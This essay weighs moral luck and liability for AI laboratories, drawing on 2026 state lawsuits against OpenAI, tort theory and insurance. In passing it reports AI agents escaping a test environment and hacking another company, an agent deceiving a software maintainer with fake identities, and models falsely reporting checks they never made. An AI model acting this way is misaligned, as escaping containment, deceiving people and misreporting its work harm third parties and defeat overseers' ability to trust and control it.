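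Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims to the public. Their evidence includes OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status, its unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the age ratings of 12 and over or 13 and over that it claimed for its app. The states also say that OpenAI designed some models to be sycophantic (excessively agreeable) and to mimic human emotion so that users would come to depend on them.

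Arizona's complaint has five parts, which Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, summarises. Three allege deception:

- false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings;
- hiding design features that make users dependent;
- failing to secure its testing environments and hiding the resulting hacking by its AI agents from consumers.

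The other two claims allege unfairness. One concerns a dangerous and addictive product released without enough testing or age checks. The other concerns "unlicensed, unverified, and often inaccurate" medical, legal and accounting advice, and comes closest to the medicines case. A state could in principle prove all five claims without finding anyone who was injured.

The office of Arizona's Attorney General, Kris Mayes, also says that OpenAI led Arizonans to "increasingly trust and rely on the company and its product" by misleading the public about its safety, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud*. If that is true, the company's statements helped create the trust without which a chatbot's false assurance can't hurt anybody.

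The states are asking for civil penalties, damages, the profits made from young users who suffered harm, and orders that would change how ChatGPT works, especially with young people. OpenAI says that it has introduced protections for younger users and will keep improving its safeguards. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that the allegations have not been proven in court.

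These suits depend on luck more than their legal basis suggests. The complaints describe violence, suicide and dangerous medical advice at length, and they refer to the families' cases. Arkansas adds claims of negligence and defective design, which normally require harm. The states also chose to sue the company with the best-known chatbot and the best-known alleged victims. Even when a statute doesn't require injury, officials can still overlook a company that nobody has complained about.

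California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, raises this point. It followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. The state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure and the public, making the company a public nuisance, the legal term for conduct that threatens the community at large. He also calls its safety promises deceptive. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

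Pusateri's reply is the complaint an unlucky laboratory would make. If other companies run the same risks, that is a reason to investigate them too, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's conduct was acceptable. The FTC seems to have looked beyond OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan cites a report that on the day of the eight suits the agency sent both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each.

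### Should compensation wait for an injury?

Consumer-protection law treats the two laboratories alike, but the largest sums in a negligence case depend on whether somebody got hurt. The legal scholars Christopher Schroeder and Jeremy Waldron have both condemned this difference as morally arbitrary. Schroeder would prefer that careless people pool the costs of the risks they create. Handfield and Pisciotta describe a similar rule, under which everyone who imposes a risk pays its expected cost and the money goes to those who suffer harm. Suppose that ten laboratories each expect to cause 0.1 serious injuries a year, and that each injury costs $2 million. Each laboratory would pay $200,000 a year, and the $2 million total would cover the one injury they cause in an average year.

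Enoch extends his case for equal treatment to the law. He thinks that luck can't change people's moral standing and that the law should reflect that standing, so he holds that there is always some reason against letting luck change their legal position, although other reasons may outweigh it. Herstein replies that some legal positions make no real difference to a person's interests, such as guilt under an obscure law that nobody enforces. This is a fair objection to a claim about every case, but it doesn't apply to legal positions that seriously affect a person's interests, such as a driver's liability for millions.

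Goldberg and Zipursky defend the damage requirement. They hold that a person can be responsible for a wrong without having controlled everything relevant to it. They also distinguish two kinds of luck in negligence law. Causal luck affects whether a careless act does damage, and how much. Compliance luck affects whether someone's efforts to meet the legal standard succeed, as when a clumsy driver tries hard and still falls short. In their view, causal luck is unavoidable because negligence law exists to let people who have been wronged seek redress from whoever wronged them. The lucky laboratory owes no damages because it injured no one, which doesn't imply that it was less careless than its competitor.

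In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, Zipursky (2011) distinguishes how far an act expresses a person's faults from whether an event is her doing. The two laboratories' conduct expresses their faults equally, but only the unlucky one has injured a woman. This resembles Zimmerman's distinction between the degree and the scope of blame, and it lets the law attach a debt to the injury without making a claim about the degree of blame.

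The defence works well for the injured woman but less well for everybody else. If the lucky laboratory wronged a thousand people by misleading them, a law of redress ought to offer them something too. Goldberg and Zipursky could answer that negligence is the wrong of injuring someone through carelessness, so those people haven't suffered that wrong. Schroeder could ask why the law should define the wrong so narrowly, since a trespasser can be liable to his neighbour without damaging anything. One practical answer is that a thousand claims over false beliefs that harmed nobody would take up the courts' time for very little benefit, and a public agency can seek one order that covers them all.

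McCarthy accepts that imposing a risk is a wrong and still defends the usual practice. Suppose that a company owes something to everyone it endangers. It could pay each person the expected cost of the risk. With the figures above, a one in ten million chance of losing $2 million is worth 20 cents a year to each user, or $200,000 for a million users. Or it could guarantee them all full compensation if they get hurt. The guarantee leaves each user no worse off in expectation, and it costs the company the same on average, because it pays $2 million about once every ten years. On this view, the lucky laboratory has met the same obligation as its competitor, because it gave its users the same guarantee, even though it never had to pay.

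The guarantee of compensation is worth less when an injured person might not be able to collect. If people trace only one in ten of the injuries a chatbot causes back to it, the guarantee is worth 2 cents instead of 20. Its value falls further if the company can't pay, as when Waldron's unlucky driver goes bankrupt. And nobody can compensate a person for her own death. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hospital visitor whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. Paying her now for the risk might do her more good than compensating her later if she develops the disease.

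Charging for risk would not remove luck altogether either. Handfield and Pisciotta concede that people have more control over the risks they impose than over the harm they cause, but not complete control. If two laboratories followed the same careless training recipe with different random seeds, and only one happened to produce an honest model, that laboratory would impose less risk on its users and so owe less.

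## Judging the whole industry when only some models cause harm

Charging companies for the risks they impose would mean charging every company that runs the same risk, including those whose models injure nobody. Suppose ten laboratories, instead of two, train, test and release their models with the same carelessness, and each has an expected harm of 0.1 serious injuries a year. Each then has a 9.5% chance of injuring at least one person this year. The expected total across all ten is one injury, so there is a 63% chance that at least one laboratory injures somebody.

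### What people can learn from one injury

The directors of each laboratory can truthfully say that their model will probably hurt nobody this year, but the ten models together will probably hurt someone. In about 37% of years no laboratory's model hurts anyone, in 39% exactly one does, and in the rest two or more do.

Suppose that a model from one of the ten laboratories injures someone. An observer who already knows that all ten work in the same way may learn from this how dangerous their shared practice is, but not how careful that laboratory was compared with the others. Say she thought the practice equally likely to cause an expected 0.1 injuries per laboratory or only 0.01. The chance of at least one injury among the ten is 63% on the higher figure and 9.5% on the lower, so the news should raise her confidence in the higher figure from 50% to 87%. Because all ten laboratories share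 the practice, she has as much reason to be wary of a lucky laboratory's model as of the one that injured someone.

The more companies' practices differ, the less we can infer about the others from harm caused by one company's model. If only three of nine competitors test their models the way the unlucky company does, the harm is a warning about those three and weak evidence about the other six. A regulator who hears of an injury needs to find out quickly which other companies test the same way, and every competitor has a motive to deny that it does.

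### Blame for the practice and blame for the injury

Michael Zimmerman holds that all ten laboratories are equally to blame for how they released their models. The unlucky one is also to blame for an injury, but on his view this does not make it more blameworthy than the others. Michael Moore holds that it does. With the invented figures used earlier, 10 units of blame for a careless release and 5 for an injury, the ten laboratories together deserve 100 units if Zimmerman is right and 105 if Moore is. So on Moore's view the injury raises one laboratory's blame by 50% but the industry's total by only 5%.

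With far more users the totals diverge, but luck still has little effect on them. If each laboratory had a hundred times as many users, the expected number of injuries across all ten would be 100, and the actual number would typically be within about ten of that. If every victim added 5 units, Moore's total would be about 600, give or take 50. So even on his view, luck has only a small effect on how blameworthy the industry is as a whole, and mostly affects how the blame is divided among the companies.

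On the view that harm changes only what a company owes, the unlucky laboratory alone owes the woman an explanation and compensation.

The other nine laboratories could share the blame for her injury itself if they influenced the unlucky one. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, rates the major AI companies in its AI Safety Index. According to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had recently weakened or dropped the internal "red lines" at which they had promised to stop development. It warned that this could press other companies to lower their standards too. If the unlucky laboratory skipped its tests because its rivals had skipped theirs, the rivals helped to cause the injury. But showing this takes evidence of who influenced whom, and a company that skipped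 its tests without influencing the unlucky laboratory contributed nothing.

The other way is to treat the industry as a single agent, which is hard because it lacks the board, votes and policies that allow a company to deserve blame. The American philosopher Virginia Held argued in 1970 that people who don't form an organised group can still be responsible together for failing to organise when it is obvious that they should. Her example was a handful of strangers in a train who could stop an attack if they acted together. AI companies are better placed than the passengers because Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, where they could agree on a common test for false claims. If they never try, each is to blame for its part in that failure, even if the industry is not itself an agent.

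Blaming the whole industry risks blaming companies that did nothing wrong. If one laboratory tests its model properly while others do not, the charge that AI companies are careless is false for that laboratory.

### After the first injury

A driver who has an accident may judge his driving more harshly than if he hadn't had one. Baker (2008), in *Liability Insurance, Moral Luck, and Auto Accidents*, suggests a reason that doesn't depend on moral luck: the accident makes him more aware of the risk he took and of his chances to avoid it. Other drivers can learn the same thing by hearing about the accident. Lawyers say that someone who has been warned of a danger is "on notice".

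Before the injury, all ten laboratories should have known that their models claimed to have done checks they hadn't done. Once the unlucky laboratory publishes what happened, the other nine know that models trained and tested like theirs can injure people in this way. Releasing the models was negligent, but leaving them unchanged now is closer to recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unreasonable risk.

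The news also makes the fault easier to find. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula multiplies the risk that an agent believes it is adding by a factor that shrinks as the cost of avoiding that risk rises. A laboratory that shared the observer's doubts about the two figures would have put its own chance of injuring somebody this year at 5.3% before the news, and should now put it at 8.4%. Suppose that finding the fault used to require checking everything the model might get wrong, at a cost of 4 units, and now requires one test, at a cost of 0.5 units. If N is 10 and the repair removes the risk, the degree of blame rises from 0.053 × 0.6, or about 0.03, to 0.084 × 0.95, or about 0.08.

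This extra blame doesn't depend on luck in results. A laboratory that repairs its model within a week and one that carries on as before have made different choices, even if neither ever hurts anybody. Hindsight bias doesn't explain the blame either, because it is for what the laboratory decides to do next. The unlucky laboratory has also been warned, and if it changes nothing it commits the same new fault.

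Notice of a fault has to be specific. A competitor's engineers can do little with a headline saying that a chatbot has harmed someone, but they know what to look for if they learn that the model reported checks it never made. So a laboratory that settles quietly with its victim also wrongs people other than its own users. If the other nine laboratories learn of the fault six months late, they will cause 0.45 injuries on average in the meantime.

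### A lottery that every careless laboratory enters

Notice can't help the first victim, and it doesn't explain why only one of ten equally careless companies should pay for her injury. The American philosopher David Lewis raised the same question about crime in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989). Dee and Dum each shoot at an enemy with equal malice and determination. Dee kills his enemy and Dum misses. Lewis finds that the usual reasons for punishment don't justify punishing Dee more than Dum. They are equally wicked and equally dangerous, and the law can't deter success separately from attempts, since nobody makes a further choice to succeed.

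He then asks the reader to imagine that courts punish every attempted murder by drawing straws. A criminal who exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death draws from ten straws, eight of them fatal. Lewis changes this system one step at a time, and claims that no step makes a significant difference to its justice:

1. An official draws the straw before the trial and keeps the result secret unless the court convicts.
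2. The official announces the result at once.
3. Those who win the draw get a short prison sentence, so that people still take their trials seriously.
4. Officials re-enact the crime instead of drawing straws, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim dies.
5. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment, and the criminal loses if his victim died.

Many legal systems already use the last version. Applied to accidents, the argument would be that negligence law treats all ten laboratories alike, because it enters each one in a lottery with the same odds that the laboratory imposed on its users. The injury decides which laboratory loses and has to pay, but it doesn't make that laboratory guiltier than the others. A laboratory with ten times the expected harm also faces about ten times the liability on average, and no court has to measure the risk. That is a real advantage when nobody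 knows how often a chatbot's false answers hurt people.

Lewis sees a drawback in that the harm done is also the losing ticket, which confuses people into thinking the loser is more guilty. In a footnote he observes that if the risk were known to be fifty-fifty, the court could just as well punish the criminals whose victims lived, and nobody would then think the loser was guiltier. For laboratories with an expected harm of 0.7, a court could likewise fine the ones that injured no one. Almost everybody would find that absurd, which suggests that people don't see present law as a lottery.

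Lewis doubted his own argument, which he wrote as a debate between "Yes" and "No" over whether equal odds amount to equal treatment. He thought that Yes was winning but that truth and justice were somehow on the side of No. One of Yes's best points is that people accept lotteries for handing out burdens that they can't easily divide. An execution is such a burden, but ten companies can split a bill for compensation, so the case for a lottery is weaker for laboratories than for Dee and Dum.

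Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann (2006), in *Accident Law for Egalitarians*, raise a different objection on behalf of a careful driver called Fran. Every day she shares the road with Ed, who speeds and runs stop signs but never hits anyone. The law charges neither driver for accidents, although Ed's driving makes Fran more cautious. A careful laboratory could make a similar complaint about nine lucky ones. Their models lead people to double-check every chatbot, including the careful laboratory's, and it has paid for tests that the others skipped.

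The legal philosopher Tony Honoré argued that luck may even out over time, since a person who is held responsible for one careless act has usually got away with many others. Arthur Ripstein replied that nothing guarantees this. If each laboratory were expected to injure 0.1 people a year, 37% of laboratories would have injured nobody after ten years and 26% would have injured two people or more.

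### Sharing the cost

Waldron uses the example of a driver called Fate, whose glance at a shoe sale ruined him, to argue for something better than a lottery. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann quote him as calling the lottery "macabrely appropriate", but he thinks imposing it is arbitrary if there is a better way to compensate victims. Like Schroeder, he would have careless people pool the cost of the accidents that some of them cause.

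Ripstein objects that such a pool is arbitrary too. If it is unfair for chance to decide who pays, it is hard to see why only victims of carelessness should draw on the pool, since someone blinded by illness is just as unlucky as someone blinded by a careless driver. Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann accept this and conclude that both should receive equal compensation. Keating replies that people have reason to resent mistreatment by others but not bad luck from nature, so a society can reasonably treat the two differently. His reply seems right for the woman with the chatbot, whose complaint is about what a company did to her. The bigger problem is the practical one of identifying who should contribute. Nobody sees most drivers' lapses, and only someone who has looked inside the nine lucky laboratories can tell that they belong in the pool.

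Keating would drop the question of carelessness. He distinguishes a "world of acts", in which accidents are isolated events between strangers, from a "world of activities", in which large organisations do the same thing so often that some accidents are certain. A firm that makes enough bottles of Coke will make some that explode. Which bottle injures whom is luck, but the number of injuries is predictable, and the firm can include their cost in the price. He thinks this is fair because those who benefit from a risky activity then bear its burdens. Some laws already work this way, for example by making employers pay for their workers' accidents on the job or by spreading the cost of black lung disease across the coal industry.

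The legal theorist Ernest Weinrib would say that judging the whole industry breaks the link between the person who does harm and the person who suffers it. Keating answers that imposing a risk is like buying a lottery ticket, and that nobody would speak of the "unity of purchasing and winning". His comparison is persuasive about two equally careless drivers, but it gives the injured woman no reason to accept an apology from ten companies when one of them misled her.

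Herstein lists strict liability, or liability without fault, among the legal rules that depend most on luck, whereas Keating says it reduces luck. They are describing different arrangements. Making one small company pay for accidents it couldn't reasonably have prevented exposes it to more luck, while spreading those costs over a whole activity exposes each company to less if the activity is large enough. Ten laboratories that together expect one injury a year may be too few, since they could easily have none one year and three the next.

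Spreading the cost also weakens each company's reason to take care. Suppose an injury costs $2 million and a laboratory can expect to cause 0.1 injuries a year, at an expected cost of $200,000. A $50,000 test would eliminate that risk. If the laboratory pays for its own accidents, the test saves it more than it costs. If the ten laboratories split every bill equally, the test saves it only $20,000, and the other nine get the rest of the benefit. Charging riskier companies more would solve this, but somebody would have to measure their risks.

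### When nobody knows whose product did the harm

Courts have sometimes made a group pay because the victim couldn't tell which member had injured him. Keating cites *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one of them hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable, since neither could show that the shot wasn't his.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) the same court applied a similar idea to an industry. Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made the drug to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which had made her mother's tablets. The court allowed her to sue manufacturers that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it could prove it hadn't made the tablets.

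Market-share liability is meant for cases where the victim can't show whose product caused the harm. In the ten-laboratory case, the woman knows whose chatbot she asked, so the other nine companies would still pay nothing. The rule might help someone who had consulted several chatbots and kept no record, or who had used an app that didn't disclose whose model it ran.

The main objection is that AI models aren't interchangeable as DES was. In the software tests described earlier, one company's model deceived far more often than another's, and dividing damages by sales would ignore that difference. Group liability can also fall on people who did no harm. Keating describes a patient who came out of an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and won a judgment against everyone he had sued, because none of them could clear themselves. It later appeared that the surgery hadn't caused the injury.

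### Insurance, and the risks nobody can insure

Insurance pools the cost of accidents without changing the rules about who is liable. Each laboratory pays an annual premium, and the insurer pays when one of them injures somebody. Baker says this removes luck completely only if the policy covers everything the insured person might owe and its price depends on how riskily that person behaves rather than on what happens to result.

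American car insurance fails the first test on paper but mostly passes it in practice. When Baker wrote, the typical legal minimum coverage was $25,000 per injured person, far less than a serious injury costs. Yet accident lawyers told researchers that individual drivers almost never paid anything themselves, because claimants settled for the insurance money. This protects careless drivers from ruin but can leave their victims with far too little compensation. Baker thinks scholars should worry less about the luck of drivers and more about the luck of the people they hit. A large AI company differs from these drivers because it usually has assets worth pursuing beyond its insurance policy, but a small developer with a dangerous model is more like them.

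Baker's other condition is harder for AI companies to meet. If an insurer raises only the unlucky laboratory's premium after the injury, luck again affects what each laboratory pays. By the reasoning about the ten models, the insurer should raise all ten premiums, because it has learned that the shared practice is dangerous. But it can do this only if it knows that the laboratories share the practice.

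Some possible harms are too large for any insurer or company to pay for. To address these, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes punitive damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system caused an ordinary injury in a way that could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would owe more than the victim lost. It would thus pay in advance for a disaster that no court could make it pay for afterwards.

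Suppose that each laboratory's practice has a one in a million chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 billion. The expected cost per laboratory is $100,000 a year. Since each laboratory causes an ordinary injury once in ten years on average, punitive damages would have to be $1 million per injury to cover that cost.

The main objection is that nobody knows the probability. If the chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, the right figure is $10 million, and a jury has no good way to choose between the two. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a limit that Weil would relax. His proposal also still depends on luck, because a laboratory that takes the same catastrophic risk but never injures anybody pays nothing.

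The table shows what the laboratories would pay under each arrangement after a single $2 million injury, if all ten have equal sales and equal risk. Under "mixed charges", one of the schemes Avraham and Kohler-Hausmann find acceptable, lucky laboratories pay their expected harm and the unlucky one pays close to full damages.

| Arrangement | Unlucky laboratory | Each lucky laboratory | What somebody has to find out |
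|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, seen as a lottery | $2 million | Nothing | Whose carelessness caused the injury |
| Pool of careless companies | $200,000 | $200,000 | Who was careless, and how much risk each took |
| Charge to the whole activity | $200,000 | $200,000 | Whether the activity caused the injury |
| Market share, if the source is unknown | $200,000 | $200,000 | Each company's sales |
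| Insurance | About $200,000 in premiums | About $200,000 in premiums | How risky each practice is |
| Mixed charges | About $2 million | $200,000 | Who caused the injury, and how much risk each took |
| Weil's punitive damages | $3 million | Nothing | How likely a catastrophe is |

Every arrangement that charges lucky companies for their own carelessness requires someone to examine what those companies do. Mixed charges would collect $3.8 million for a $2 million injury, and the surplus could compensate people whose injuries nobody had traced to a model.

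### Examining the practice itself

Judging companies by results is attractive largely because outsiders can do it. A journalist or a court can learn that a woman is in hospital without access to a laboratory's training data. Results are also hard to fake, whereas a company can publish an impressive safety policy and ignore it.

Lewis argues against relying on results when other evidence is available. He accepts that a successful crime is some evidence of a determined criminal. But suppose older criminals tended to be more determined than younger ones, and age was an even better guide to determination than success. It would still be unjust to punish people by age. If determination is what matters, a court should not treat one unreliable piece of evidence as conclusive. Likewise, someone judging how careless ten laboratories are should not look only at which of their models harmed someone.

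The AI Safety Index is an attempt to judge practices directly. The Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the 7 July 2026 edition in early December. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The areas included the current harms of models, "existential safety" (threats to humanity's survival), how companies govern themselves and how much they disclose. None of the nine earned an A in any area. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C and Meta a D+, according to 민, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The evaluators said that four of the leading companies were "moving the goalposts" on earlier safety commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

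An index like this can give a company a poor grade before it has hurt anyone, as the control principle requires. A low grade across the whole industry also corrects the impression that a scandal at one company means the others are fine. But the graders worked from public information and what the companies chose to tell them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey. Mistral, which publishes models for others to download and modify, told the news agency AFP that the framework doesn't suit its way of working. The institute also focuses mainly on extreme risks, and its overall grade combines existential safety with much more ordinary matters. Two laboratories could therefore get the same grade even if one laboratory's model falsely told ten times as many users that it had checked something.

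An auditor with access to the models could measure that directly. Suppose a careless laboratory's model gives a false assurance in one of every 1,000 test conversations about medicines, and a careful laboratory's model in one of every 10,000. In 10,000 test conversations, the auditor would expect about ten false assurances from the first model and one from the second. At a rate of 0.1 injuries a year, it would take about a century to see ten injuries from a single laboratory. But users may ask things the auditor didn't think of, and a company that knows the test can train its model to pass it. Injuries are still a useful check on audits, because if a laboratory with excellent audit results keeps injuring people, the audit is probably measuring the wrong thing.

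### Learning from near misses

Some events fall between test results and injuries because they could have caused serious harm and by chance didn't. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that an AI agent had used fake identities in dealing with a software maintainer, a person who decides which changes go into a program. The maintainer refused the agent's code. A more trusting maintainer might have accepted it, though the agent's deception would have been the same.

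This happened in a test with safeguards off, so it doesn't show how often a released product would behave this way, or that the agent's developer was careless. Careful developers let outsiders test their models without safeguards, and blaming them for the results would soon leave fewer willing to allow it. But now that the report is out, a company that releases an agent able to write to strangers can't claim that nobody could have foreseen a deception like this. Weil's punitive damages wouldn't apply to such a case, because a maintainer who refuses the code has no loss to sue over.

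Ordinary users also have near misses, far more often than they are injured. In the earlier example, about ten users of each model act on a dangerous false assurance every year, so the ten laboratories together would have about a hundred such events for every injury. In aviation, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 through which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly.

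AI companies have less reason to volunteer reports of near misses. A laboratory that searches its conversation records and reports eight near misses looks worse than a competitor that never searches and reports none. California's incident rules don't correct this, because they don't cover deception of ordinary users. If regulators required every company to search a random sample of its conversations by the same method, and had an auditor repeat some of the searches, the number of reports would depend much less on how hard each company looked.
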